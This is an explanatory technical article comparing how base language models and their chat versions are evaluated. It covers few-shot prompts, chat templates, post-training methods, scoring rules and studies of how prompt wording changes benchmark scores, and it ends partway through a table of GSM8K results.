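# Few-shot prompting of base language models compared with questioning their chat versions

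## What is a base model, what is a chat model, and how is each one questioned?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first pretrain the model, which produces a *base model* that continues text of any kind. Post-training then turns the base model into a *chat model*, which answers questions in the role of an assistant and is the version the public mostly uses. The two versions have the same architecture but different weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

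Evaluators testing what the network can do may use either version, but they usually question the two differently. They give the base model a *few-shot prompt*, which consists of a few solved examples of a task followed by an unsolved one, and read the continuation. They ask the chat model the question directly. The results can differ in accuracy, confidence and content, mostly because each phase of training rewards different things.

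### Pretraining

During pretraining, the network processes a vast collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next at each position. The algorithm minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. Truth and helpfulness lower this average only to the extent that they make text easier to predict.

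Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* illustrates next-word prediction with a detective novel that breaks off just before the detective names the murderer. A network that has tracked the plot can put more probability on the right name. Training on this task also favours any internal signal of who is writing, because an author's vocabulary, opinions and mistakes all help to predict the author's next words.

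GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made few-shot prompting widely known in 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Current recipes use far more text and split the training into stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such recipe in full, for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. It starts with general pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material for mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage on long documents. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning, so this base model was trained on assistant-like text before its post-training began.

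### Post-training, and what each stage rewards

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes post-training as a set of techniques for making base models more useful, and lists three optimisation methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also known as instruction tuning, keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts with such answers. This stage rewards answers that resemble what the contractors wrote.

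Preference training rewards approval instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the version that Ouyang and colleagues used, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, then learned to give each answer a score r such that differences in score predict the labellers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

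Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. The resulting model reflects the labellers' preferences. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that such hedging arose partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility.

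The mathematics of the penalty shows what this kind of training does to a model's probabilities. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate a known result: the ideal outcome of RLHF is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted,

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y an answer, π_ref the starting model, β the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores a single point higher. With β at 0.5 the better one ends up e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other; with β at 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. An answer's probability after such training therefore mixes how likely the text was with how well it scored, which is one reason to look separately at calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and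 how often it is right.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which targets the same optimum without a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and takes larger steps where the model currently orders the pair wrongly. In their motivating example, half the population believes a misconception. A model of human text, such as a base model, should represent that fact, but a chat model should not assert the misconception in half of its answers.

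The third method needs no human judge. *Tülu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, introduced it as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code with tests, and the algorithm reinforces the attempts that pass. The wording of an attempt and the steps leading to its answer have little effect on the reward.

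Developers combine these methods in different ways. Ettinger and colleagues made three variants of Olmo 3: one that writes out long reasoning before it answers, one that answers directly, and one made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. A base model can therefore have several post-trained versions that behave differently. The amount of post-training has also changed. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computation) for their largest reinforcement-learning run, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Lambert shows estimates by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, of how Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing is divided. Pretraining falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections, but if they are roughly right,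 it is hard to keep treating post-training as a minor final step.

The *superficial alignment hypothesis* is that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches format and style. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on six base models and their post-trained versions by comparing the models' answers with *probes*, simple classifiers that he trained on the networks' internal states. The probes were good at distinguishing German texts written by people from those written by AI, but the models' answers were not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. When the task was to judge whether negated statements were true, the probes scored at or near ceiling in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed this. These results largely support the hypothesis's claim about knowledge, but they also show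 that changing how a model expresses what it represents can make its judgements considerably better or worse. In two models that Laubrock traced stage by stage, the weights behind the change in the authorship judgement were in the early layers, not near the output.

During post-training, developers train a chat model on conversations in a fixed layout, the *chat template*, in which special tokens mark where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end. Some of these tokens come between the user's text and the model's answer. Laubrock cites comparisons of base and chat networks which suggest that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at those tokens. An evaluator who omits the template may therefore remove part of what triggers the assistant's behaviour.

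### Why a base model needs a document, not a question

A base model continues the text it is given and doesn't stop to wait for a reply. Given only the question "What's the capital of France?", it might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany, Italy and the UK, because lists of questions are common in the training text, as Understanding AI explains. If the prompt looks like a transcript, with one label before the question and another where an assistant's reply should start, the model is likely to answer. It then goes on to write the user's next question too.

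Ouyang and colleagues give similar examples from GPT-3. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. When asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options without choosing one. The team picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. They caution that such samples do not fully reflect GPT-3's ability to answer questions, because the prompts did not put it into a question-answering mode.

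Adding a few characters to the end of a prompt can be enough to make a base model answer a question. QSTN's *Guide*, a tutorial for software that puts surveys to language models, gives a small base model a question about how to spend a quiet afternoon, followed by four lettered options. The model continues with a stray remark about percentages. When the prompt instead ends in "Answer: (", the model's next token is the letter A.

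The few-shot prompt is the more systematic remedy. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, defines it as K solved examples followed by one unsolved case, with no change to the model's weights. K was typically between 10 and 100, as many as fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context window. A *one-shot* prompt contains one example and a description of the task in words, and a *zero-shot* prompt contains only the description.

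Examples show a model both the task and the form the answer should take. Brown and colleagues demonstrate this with LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word is wanted, so a language model also assigns probability to longer continuations that are valid English. The team rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank sentences, with each example followed by the missing word. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% with one example in the new form and 86.4% with several. A single example was apparently too little to establish the pattern. On factual questions, the gain varied by dataset. Accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 71.2% few-shot on TriviaQA, and from 14.4% to 41.5% on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues tentatively suggest that the gain was larger on WebQuestions because its questions, or the style of their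 answers, were unusual for GPT-3. They leave open whether examples teach a model anything new or only help it to recognise a task from its training.

The quality of the examples in a prompt also affects the quality of the model's answers. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested this on Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code and that still worked by predicting the next token. They wrote solutions to 30 programming problems, each with one subtle bug. Then they gave Codex 158 problems, each after three solved examples that were either correct or buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Chen and colleagues think it unlikely that the buggy examples merely confused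 the model, since they chose bugs that are common in public code. On their reading, the model continued the document as its apparent author would, so a careless prompt will make a base model seem less capable than it is.

### Two ways to read an answer

Once the prompt is in place, an evaluator can look at probabilities or at text.

*Option scoring* suits multiple-choice questions. The evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to each permitted answer as a continuation and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model generate any text. With lettered options, this means comparing a few single tokens. In the survey example, QSTN reports 0.658 for A, 0.227 for B, 0.054 for C and 0.061 for D. These add up to 1 because they are normalized over the four letters alone, even if the model would otherwise have generated something else.

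When answers contain several tokens, raw probability tends to favor shorter ones, because each extra token multiplies the total by another number below 1. For example, if a model gives "Sydney", as one token, a probability of 0.20, and splits "Canberra" into two tokens with probabilities 0.25 and 0.64, the total for "Canberra" is only 0.16, so "Sydney" ranks first. Correcting for length by taking the average per token (the geometric mean) gives "Canberra" 0.40, which puts it ahead. Brown and colleagues used the per-token score for most tasks. For three datasets, they instead divided an answer's probability in context by its probability after a neutral cue such as "Answer:", to offset the advantage of words that are common anyway.

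The alternative is *generation*, in which the model writes an answer and a person or program grades it. Brown and colleagues used exact match with a reference answer or measures of overlap in wording, depending on the dataset. Code allows a better test because it can be run. Generation shows what a user would see, but the evaluator must also decide where to cut off the text, since a base model that has answered will go on to the next question, and how strict to be about form. For example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" fails an exact match with "Canberra", and a chat model is more likely than a few-shot base model to reply in whole sentences.

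Because generation involves chance, the number of attempts matters as well. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The simple way to measure it is to draw k answers per problem and see whether any is right, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and used

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, and C(n−c, k) the number of ways to choose only wrong ones, so the fraction is the chance that a random handful of k contains no correct answer. If 3 of 10 samples are correct and k is 2, this gives 1 − 21/45 ≈ 0.53. A tempting shortcut takes the observed success rate of 0.3 and computes 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The shortcut is biased downwards, badly so when k is close to n. With one correct answer among ten and k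 = 10 it yields 0.65, although the ten samples do contain a correct answer.

Codex solved 28.8% of Chen and colleagues' problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Achieving the higher rate requires a way to identify a correct sample. A variant with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% with one sample. With a hundred samples, it solved 44.5% when the chosen sample was the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose. The best sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is, rises with the number of samples. For one mid-sized Codex model, it was 0.2 with one sample and 0.8 with a hundred. Two models compared at the same temperature may not both be at their best.

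### One question in four cells

Either model can be given either kind of prompt, so there are four ways to ask for the capital of Australia. In the table, square brackets stand for the chat template's special tokens. The last column is predicted from each model's training, not measured.

| Weights | Prompt | Likely continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Question: What is the capital of Kenya? Answer: Nairobi. Question: What is the capital of Canada? Answer: Ottawa. Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer: | "Canberra", then a new question in the same form |
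| Chat | Question: What is the capital of Kenya? Answer: Nairobi. Question: What is the capital of Canada? Answer: Ottawa. Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer: | "Canberra", perhaps with a remark added |
| Base | [user's turn opens] What is the capital of Australia? [user's turn closes] [assistant's turn opens] | Hard to predict: an answer if the training text held dialogues in a similar layout, otherwise possibly more questions |
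| Chat | [user's turn opens] What is the capital of Australia? [user's turn closes] [assistant's turn opens] | A sentence naming Canberra, then the token that ends the turn |

The usual comparison is between the top row, where the base weights get a few-shot document, and the bottom row, where the chat weights get a question in the chat template. Giving each model the input that suits it is reasonable if the aim is to measure its best performance. But the weights and the prompt change together, so the difference in scores cannot be attributed to either one alone.

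An invented example shows how misleading this can be. If the four cells, from top to bottom, score 70%, 68%, 40% and 75% on some test, the usual comparison finds that the chat model is 5 points better. With the few-shot document held fixed, post-training lowers the score by 2 points, and switching the chat model to the template then raises it by 7. With the template held fixed, post-training raises the score by 35 points, because the base model does so poorly with that prompt. All of these differences are correct, but only a test that fills all four cells would reveal them all.

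Human labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models received the same plain instruction. The figure fell to 71% when Ouyang and colleagues put a few-shot prefix before GPT-3's instructions. They chose the prefix through a small contest in which two of them each spent an hour looking for good ones. The 85% figure isolates the change of weights, under a prompt that favours InstructGPT. In the 71% comparison, the prompts differ as well as the weights, and the smaller gap suggests that part of the original difference came from how people had been prompting GPT-3.

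*Default behaviour* is what a model does with an ordinary prompt and no special effort. *Capability* is what it can do under a stated kind and amount of *elicitation*, meaning any effort to get its best performance, whether through prompting, sampling, tools or fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it can be made to perform the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or by any other technique that draws on what is latent in the model without adding anything new. By that standard, Codex was capable of better code than it wrote after three buggy examples. The boundary between drawing out an ability and adding one is less clear, and evaluators disagree about it.

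## How much do the prompt and the scoring rule change the result?

The gap between a base model's few-shot score and its chat version's score on a direct question mixes three effects. In the invented example of the four cells, the gap was 5 points (75% against 70%), and it splits into

weights effect + format effect + interaction = (−2) + (−30) + 37 = 5

The weights effect is the change in score from replacing the base model with the chat model while keeping the document (68 − 70 = −2). The format effect is the change from replacing the document with the template while keeping the base model (40 − 70 = −30). The interaction is what remains of the total change after subtracting these two effects. It is 37 points, because switching to the template raises the chat model's score by 7 points and lowers the base model's by 30.

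How the 5-point difference splits between weights and format depends on which prompt is used to compare the models. If both models get the template, the weights effect is 35 points instead of −2. Averaging over the two prompts gives 16.5 points for the weights and −11.5 for the format, which also add up to 5. An evaluator who reports "the effect of post-training" as one number therefore has to say which prompt it was measured under. Comparing two scoring rules as well gives eight combinations of model, prompt and scoring rule instead of four combinations of model and prompt.

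Few experiments test every combination of model version, prompt and scoring rule. Several hold the weights fixed and change only the prompt or the scoring rule, and this often changes the results by more than the gaps people attribute to training.

### One set of weights, four prompts

Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *BOSE* that base models often fail to understand evaluation questions, so their scores understate what they can do. They gave six base models five mathematics tests and one multi-step logic test, using four prompts. Two prompts opened with the kind of instruction evaluators write for chat models, telling the model that it was an expert and that it should reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The other two had only the labels "Problem:" and "Solution:". Each kind had one version with solved examples and one without. For the labelled prompts, generation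 stopped as soon as the model wrote "Problem:" again, so it could not invent a new question.

The table gives each base model's average accuracy over the six tests, in per cent.

| Base model | Instruction | Instruction and examples | Labels | Labels and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.7 | 22.0 | 13.5 | 44.9 |
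| Gemma-2-27B | 7.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 35.6 | 48.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 60.5 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, adding examples to the instruction gains 7.6 points and replacing the instruction with labels gains 11.3, but doing both gains 32.4. This is more than the sum of the separate gains, probably because the labels show where each example begins and ends.

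The Qwen models, by contrast, did well with the bare instruction and worse when examples were added to it. These averages contradict the claim by Luan and colleagues that few-shot prompts always outperform zero-shot prompts in the same template. The examples in the instruction prompt followed one another without labels, which may have made it unclear where a solution should end. Qwen's pretraining text may have contained instructions, as Olmo 3's did, which could explain the high scores with the bare instruction, but Luan and colleagues do not test this.

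A low score can mean that the model wrote wrong answers or that the scoring program failed to find the right ones. On the Minerva Math test, Qwen2.5-72B scored 36.0% with the instruction and exactly 0% with labels alone. The labels don't mention a boxed answer, so the zero probably reflects the scoring. To measure this effect, Luan and colleagues had a language model re-grade outputs on three tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage of labels and examples over the bare instruction shrank only slightly, from 33 to 31 points, 22 to 19 and 16 to 14. The better prompt therefore helped mostly by leading the model to write more correct solutions, rather than by making them easier to find.

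Luan and colleagues also tested whether base models given the better prompt rank in the same order as their chat versions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when they are reversed. For six Llama models, the average τ rose from 0.41 to 0.78, but these models range from 1 to 70 billion weights, and models that differ so much in size are comparatively easy to rank. Among 16 checkpoints from the team's own training runs, τ rose from 0.07 to only 0.26, which is weak support for using the prompt to choose between similar base models.

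The chat models received only the instruction prompt. The experiment therefore covers three of the four combinations of model and prompt, and it remains unknown whether the prompt's effect differs between base and chat models.

### Training a prompt instead of writing one

Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, replace the search for good wording with a short training run. A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Soft-prompt tuning puts a few extra vectors, which need not correspond to any word, in front of the question. Training adjusts these vectors to raise the probability that the model assigns to the reference answers in the required format, while the model's weights stay fixed. Erkan and colleagues train ten vectors for 80 steps on about 640 examples.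 For a model with 7 billion weights, the ten vectors contain about 42,000 numbers.

A prompt of only ten vectors can teach a model the answer format without teaching it the answers. It has little capacity to memorise facts, and the training questions have different answers but a common layout, so the easiest way to make all the reference answers more probable is to encode that layout.

In a blog post with the same title, Erkan illustrates this with a word problem about seashells whose answer is 16. The base model works out 16, then repeats the question and answers 8. The benchmark requires the answer to follow four hash signs, so the response gets no credit. After tuning, the model writes the working, the hash signs and 16, then stops.

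Erkan and colleagues support the claim with two scores. The format score counts answers in the required form, right or wrong. The knowledge score counts correct answers in any form. For multiple-choice questions, it treats the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer. For open questions, a second language model checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the output. Across seven models and seven datasets, the format score rose to 90–100% during tuning, while the knowledge score stayed flat.

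That is decent evidence that such a short run adds few facts, but the knowledge score for open questions gives a base model credit if it rambles through several answers and any of them is right. Tuning stops the rambling, which should lower the score, so the score could stay flat despite a real improvement of similar size. The three-example prompt that Erkan and colleagues used for comparison was also weak, with exact-match scores near zero on most datasets. Luan and colleagues' results suggest that clear labels and a stopping rule would have raised those scores, though three examples still provide far less information than 640.

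Trained vectors can also convey more than format. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) used them to get four language models to rate chatbot replies as human annotators had. For some models, the vectors conveyed much of the rating task even after the team removed the written scoring guide. They trained 32 vectors on 9,615 examples in three passes, about 45 times as much training as Erkan and colleagues used. Whether soft-prompt tuning teaches only format therefore depends on its size and length, and each new set-up needs its own check.

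Careful wording can sometimes achieve as much as training. Janusko and colleagues measured agreement with the annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and negative values mean systematic disagreement. Qwen 3.5 9B scored −0.40 when it rated toxicity with a short scoring guide, and 0.76, with the same weights, when it was given the longer guideline that the annotators had used. Llama 3.1 8B went from −0.54 to 0.64. Part of its trouble with the short guide was that it had the scale upside down, and reversing those ratings raised the agreement to 0.39. An evaluator who saw only the short-guide results might have concluded that these models cannot recognise toxic text.

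### Ranking statements and choosing answers

An evaluator can also change the task from choosing an answer to judging which sentence is the most probable. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, compared the two on 95 open models, base and chat, with between 0.1 and 104 billion weights. They took 88,910 questions from ten multiple-choice datasets and had a language model turn every option into a statement. A question about Australia's capital would become "The capital of Australia is Canberra", "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and so on. The model under test saw each statement by itself, and its choice was the one with the lowest *perplexity*,

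perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

where N is the number of tokens. This is the inverse of Brown and colleagues' per-token score. In the other condition the model saw the instructions, the question and all its options, and wrote an answer.

Accuracy in ranking statements rose slowly with model size and was nearly the same for base and chat models. Accuracy in written answers rose much faster. Small models often did worse at writing answers than at ranking statements, while large models did far better at writing. Chat models started to do better at writing than at ranking at a smaller size than base models did. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly improves how a model turns its diffuse preferences into a definite choice and does little to the preferences themselves.

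In a control experiment, the evaluators scored the options by likelihood but kept the question and all the options in the prompt. The results followed the same pattern as written answers, so whether the model saw the task and the alternatives mattered more than whether the evaluators read probabilities or text. A statement's perplexity also depends on its wording, so a true sentence with an unusual word can score worse than a smoothly worded false one. Chat models received their chat template and a differently worded final line, so the earlier crossover reflects the prompt as well as the weights.

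Luan and colleagues had tried a similar change for multiple-choice tests, dropping the list of options and scoring each option's text as a continuation of the question. They measured how steadily scores rose during pretraining, using the agreement (Kendall's τ) between score and amount of training. For a model with 1 billion weights, τ rose from 0.64 to 0.85 on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and from 0.38 to 0.78 on a harder version. For a model with 2 billion weights, τ rose only a little on MMLU and fell slightly on a Chinese counterpart. Together with the crossover, this suggests that hiding the options suits small or barely trained models but understates the ability of large ones.

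### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Scoring by letter has another problem with chat models, which often begin with a sentence such as "The correct answer is ...". The four letters then share only a small part of the probability, so the evaluator is comparing openings that the model would rarely produce.

Suppose that a chat model starts its reply with a bare letter 4% of the time: 2.5% for B, 1% for A and 0.5% for the other letters combined. The other 96% of replies start with a sentence, and 80% of those go on to choose A and 15% choose B. Letter scoring gives B as the answer, with a normalized probability of 0.025/0.04 = 62.5%, because it reflects only the 4% of replies that start with a letter. But across all full replies, the model chooses A 0.01 + 0.96 × 0.80 ≈ 78% of the time and B only 17%.

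The two groups of replies can favour different options because the model conditions on what it has already written, so part of a sentence or several lines of reasoning can change the probabilities of the letters. A model may also begin a refusal, which letter scoring ignores. Janusko and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in one of their own measurements, which picks the most probable of five digits even when all five are improbable. Bondielli and colleagues credit 2024 work by Wang and others with the general observation that letter choices and token probabilities can diverge.

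Few-shot prompts make this less of a problem for base models, because each example ends in a bare letter and the model will probably answer with one too. An evaluator can check by adding up the probabilities of the permitted letters before normalizing. If the total is small, the choice of letter is weak evidence of what the model would write. Starting the assistant's reply with "Answer: (" raises the total but prevents the model from reasoning first.

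### Giving chat models a sentence to complete

Evaluators can avoid the difference in prompts by giving both versions the same unfinished text. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, did this with 41 open models. In each of their 192 passages a character puts an object in one place and a second character moves it, either in front of the first character or in their absence. The passage breaks off just before the place where the first character thinks the object is, or will look for it. The score is the difference between two log-probabilities:

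log p(original place) − log p(new place)

The value should be positive if the first character missed the move and negative if they saw it. By this standard, the models were right 56.4% of the time on average, compared with 82.7% for human participants. The base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B tied for the best model score, 74.5%. Trott and colleagues also tested which properties of a model predicted its accuracy. Models with ten times as many weights were on average about 8 percentage points more accurate, but instruction tuning had no significant effect.

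Changing the weights while keeping the document fixed had an effect too small to detect here. The effect might differ in a conversation, so Trott and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned models by having them answer a question instead of completing a sentence, to match how developers had trained them.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) also uses incomplete sentences for both base and chat models, partly on the grounds that chat models "can complete sentences equally well". As the paper notes, this removes one difference between the tests. But completing a sentence outside its chat template is unfamiliar to a chat model, just as answering a question is to a base model. Using an identical prompt isolates the effect of the weights under that prompt, but may not show either model at its best.

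### Two tokens that nearly double a score

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) report the smallest prompt change so far that has a large effect. They fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the tokens were a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". The model's accuracy with one sample per problem rose from 42% to 78% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, but it made little difference on a programming test.

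The team noticed the effect in the model's own answers. Olmo began 50% of its correct answers and 14% of its incorrect ones with the full stop and line breaks. Its overall accuracy was 42%, so it was right about 72% of the time when it began this way and about 30% of the time otherwise. The model already showed the ability in some of its ordinary samples, and its average was low largely because of how its answers began.

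To find a good opening, Wang and colleagues listed 20 that the model was already likely to produce. With each opening, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 training problems. They then chose the opening whose answers agreed most with one another, which requires no answer key. For Olmo, the chosen opening scored within 1.1 percentage points of the best of 500.

Longer answers explain only part of the gain. The opening increased the average length of Olmo's answers from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced answers about twice that length and scored below the unassisted model. When the team cut all answers to the same length, the chosen opening scored higher at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.

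The effect comes from Olmo's midtraining data, in which "okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the data and retrained the model. When its answers started with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. "Chicken" has nothing to do with mathematics, so the model must have learned to associate the word with documents in which reasoning follows.

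These results suggest that the prompt affects more than format. Erkan and colleagues found that format improved but the rate of correct answers stayed flat, whereas Luan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found large gains in correct answers without changing the models' weights. The studies used different models, prompts and tests, which may explain some of the disagreement. But in mathematics, format includes whether the model writes out its reasoning, and a prompt that changes this can also change the answer. The 42% baseline came from a prompt without solved examples, so the 36-point gain does not show that an opening word beats a good few-shot prompt.

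### What a fair comparison must hold equal

The base and chat models need the same solved examples. Ideally, each model gets them both as a document and inside the chat template, so that all four combinations of model and format have a score. Models also pick up stylistic habits from the examples. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) deals with this by giving base models three examples in two forms, one with lists and emphasis intact and one with this formatting removed. If the results differ, some of the gap between the base and chat models may come from the examples' layout.

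The effort spent on prompts is harder to equalise. Luan and colleagues designed their best prompt for base models and gave the chat models a standard one. Wang and colleagues chose their openings by searching on the base models. Both choices suit a study of what a base model can do, but a comparison of the two versions should give each the same number of candidate prompts and the same amount of labelled data. Tuning prompts only for the base model would bias the result, since Erkan and colleagues found that soft prompts can help post-trained models as well.

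The scoring rule should be the same for both versions and should not depend on an answer format that only one of them tends to use, such as a bare letter. Reporting a strict score next to a lenient one, as in Luan and colleagues' re-grading, shows how much of a gap comes from answers that the strict rule missed.

Both versions also need the same number of attempts and the same limit on answer length. Wang and colleagues drew 32 answers per problem, with up to 31,744 tokens each. Luan and colleagues let each model write a single answer, taking the most probable token at every step. If a base model were tested in one of these ways and a chat model in the other, the testing method could affect the difference in their scores, as well as the training. Evaluators can use a different sampling temperature for each version if they tune it on separate problems.

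Finally, evaluators should make these choices on questions that they do not use for the final score. Wang and colleagues used training problems to pick one opening per model and prompt, then kept it for every test. In their headline results, Janusko and colleagues instead used whichever of two tuned versions did better on the test set, which makes the reported agreement somewhat too high. The risk of an inflated score grows with the number of prompts an evaluator tries, and it applies equally to evaluators who fine-tune every model before testing it.

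## Do base models answer benchmark questions better or worse than their chat versions?

Neither base models nor their chat versions consistently score higher on questions with short, checkable answers. When both get the same solved examples, their average scores are usually within a few points of each other. Some researchers report much larger gaps, but mostly from experiments that also used different sampling methods or answer formats for the two versions.

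### GPT-4 on exams written for people

The best-known early comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested the GPT-4 base model and the version trained with RLHF on the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams, in subjects from chemistry to wine. The few-shot prompt was a document headed "Answer key" that included an explanation with each solved problem. The model wrote an explanation for the new problem and then chose a letter. OpenAI describes the same prompting method for both versions, so only the model weights differ in the comparison.

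The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. The table lists the ten exams with the largest gaps, in per cent. US school pupils take AP exams at the end of university-level courses.

| Exam | Base | RLHF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3 | 71.7 | +13.4 |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics competition) | 20.0 | 32.0 | +12.0 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7 | 63.3 | +11.6 |
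| GRE Quantitative (graduate admission) | 57.5 | 67.5 | +10.0 |
| AP Physics 2 | 62.2 | 71.1 | +8.9 |
| AP Art History | 72.5 | 66.2 | −6.3 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 83.3 | 76.7 | −6.6 |
| SAT Writing (university admission) | 90.9 | 84.1 | −6.8 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7 | 57.8 | −8.9 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0 | 76.7 | −13.3 |

The base model did better on 15 of the 28 exams and the RLHF version on 13, with an average absolute difference of 5.5 points. Much of the difference could be chance. The AMC 12 has only 25 questions, so its 12-point gap amounts to three questions. The RLHF version did better in chemistry and physics but worse in calculus and on the mathematics section of the SAT, so RLHF did not consistently help with calculation.

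Treating the 28 gaps as a random sample gives the 0.3-point average a standard error of about 1.3 points. The results rule out a large average effect of RLHF on these exams, but not one of 2 points. OpenAI concludes that GPT-4's exam abilities come mainly from pretraining, which is reasonable for multiple-choice questions with worked examples. OpenAI did not compare the two models on essays and other free-response questions, because its way of sampling those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

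RLHF made a much bigger difference on TruthfulQA, a test that pairs questions with wrong answers that OpenAI calls "statistically appealing". The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better at it than GPT-3.5, while the RLHF version was far better. One question asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks and offers the proverb as a wrong option. A base model may choose the proverb because the sentence usually continues that way in human text.

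Preference training can reward the true answer over the familiar one without teaching the model any new facts about dogs. However, OpenAI did not check whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain may come from training on the test questions. GPT-4 also still gave some familiar but wrong answers. When asked for the surname of an American singer called Elvis whose father was an actor, it answered "Presley" instead of "Perkins".

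### One attempt or twenty

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, report far larger gaps, mostly in favour of base models. They tested base and chat versions of eight open models, with between 0.6 billion and a trillion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the chat version of Llama3-70B scored 32.67 points below the base version with no solved examples in the prompt, and 3.86 points below it with eight. The table gives the results for all eight models, in per cent.

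| Model | Base, no examples | Chat, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Chat, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
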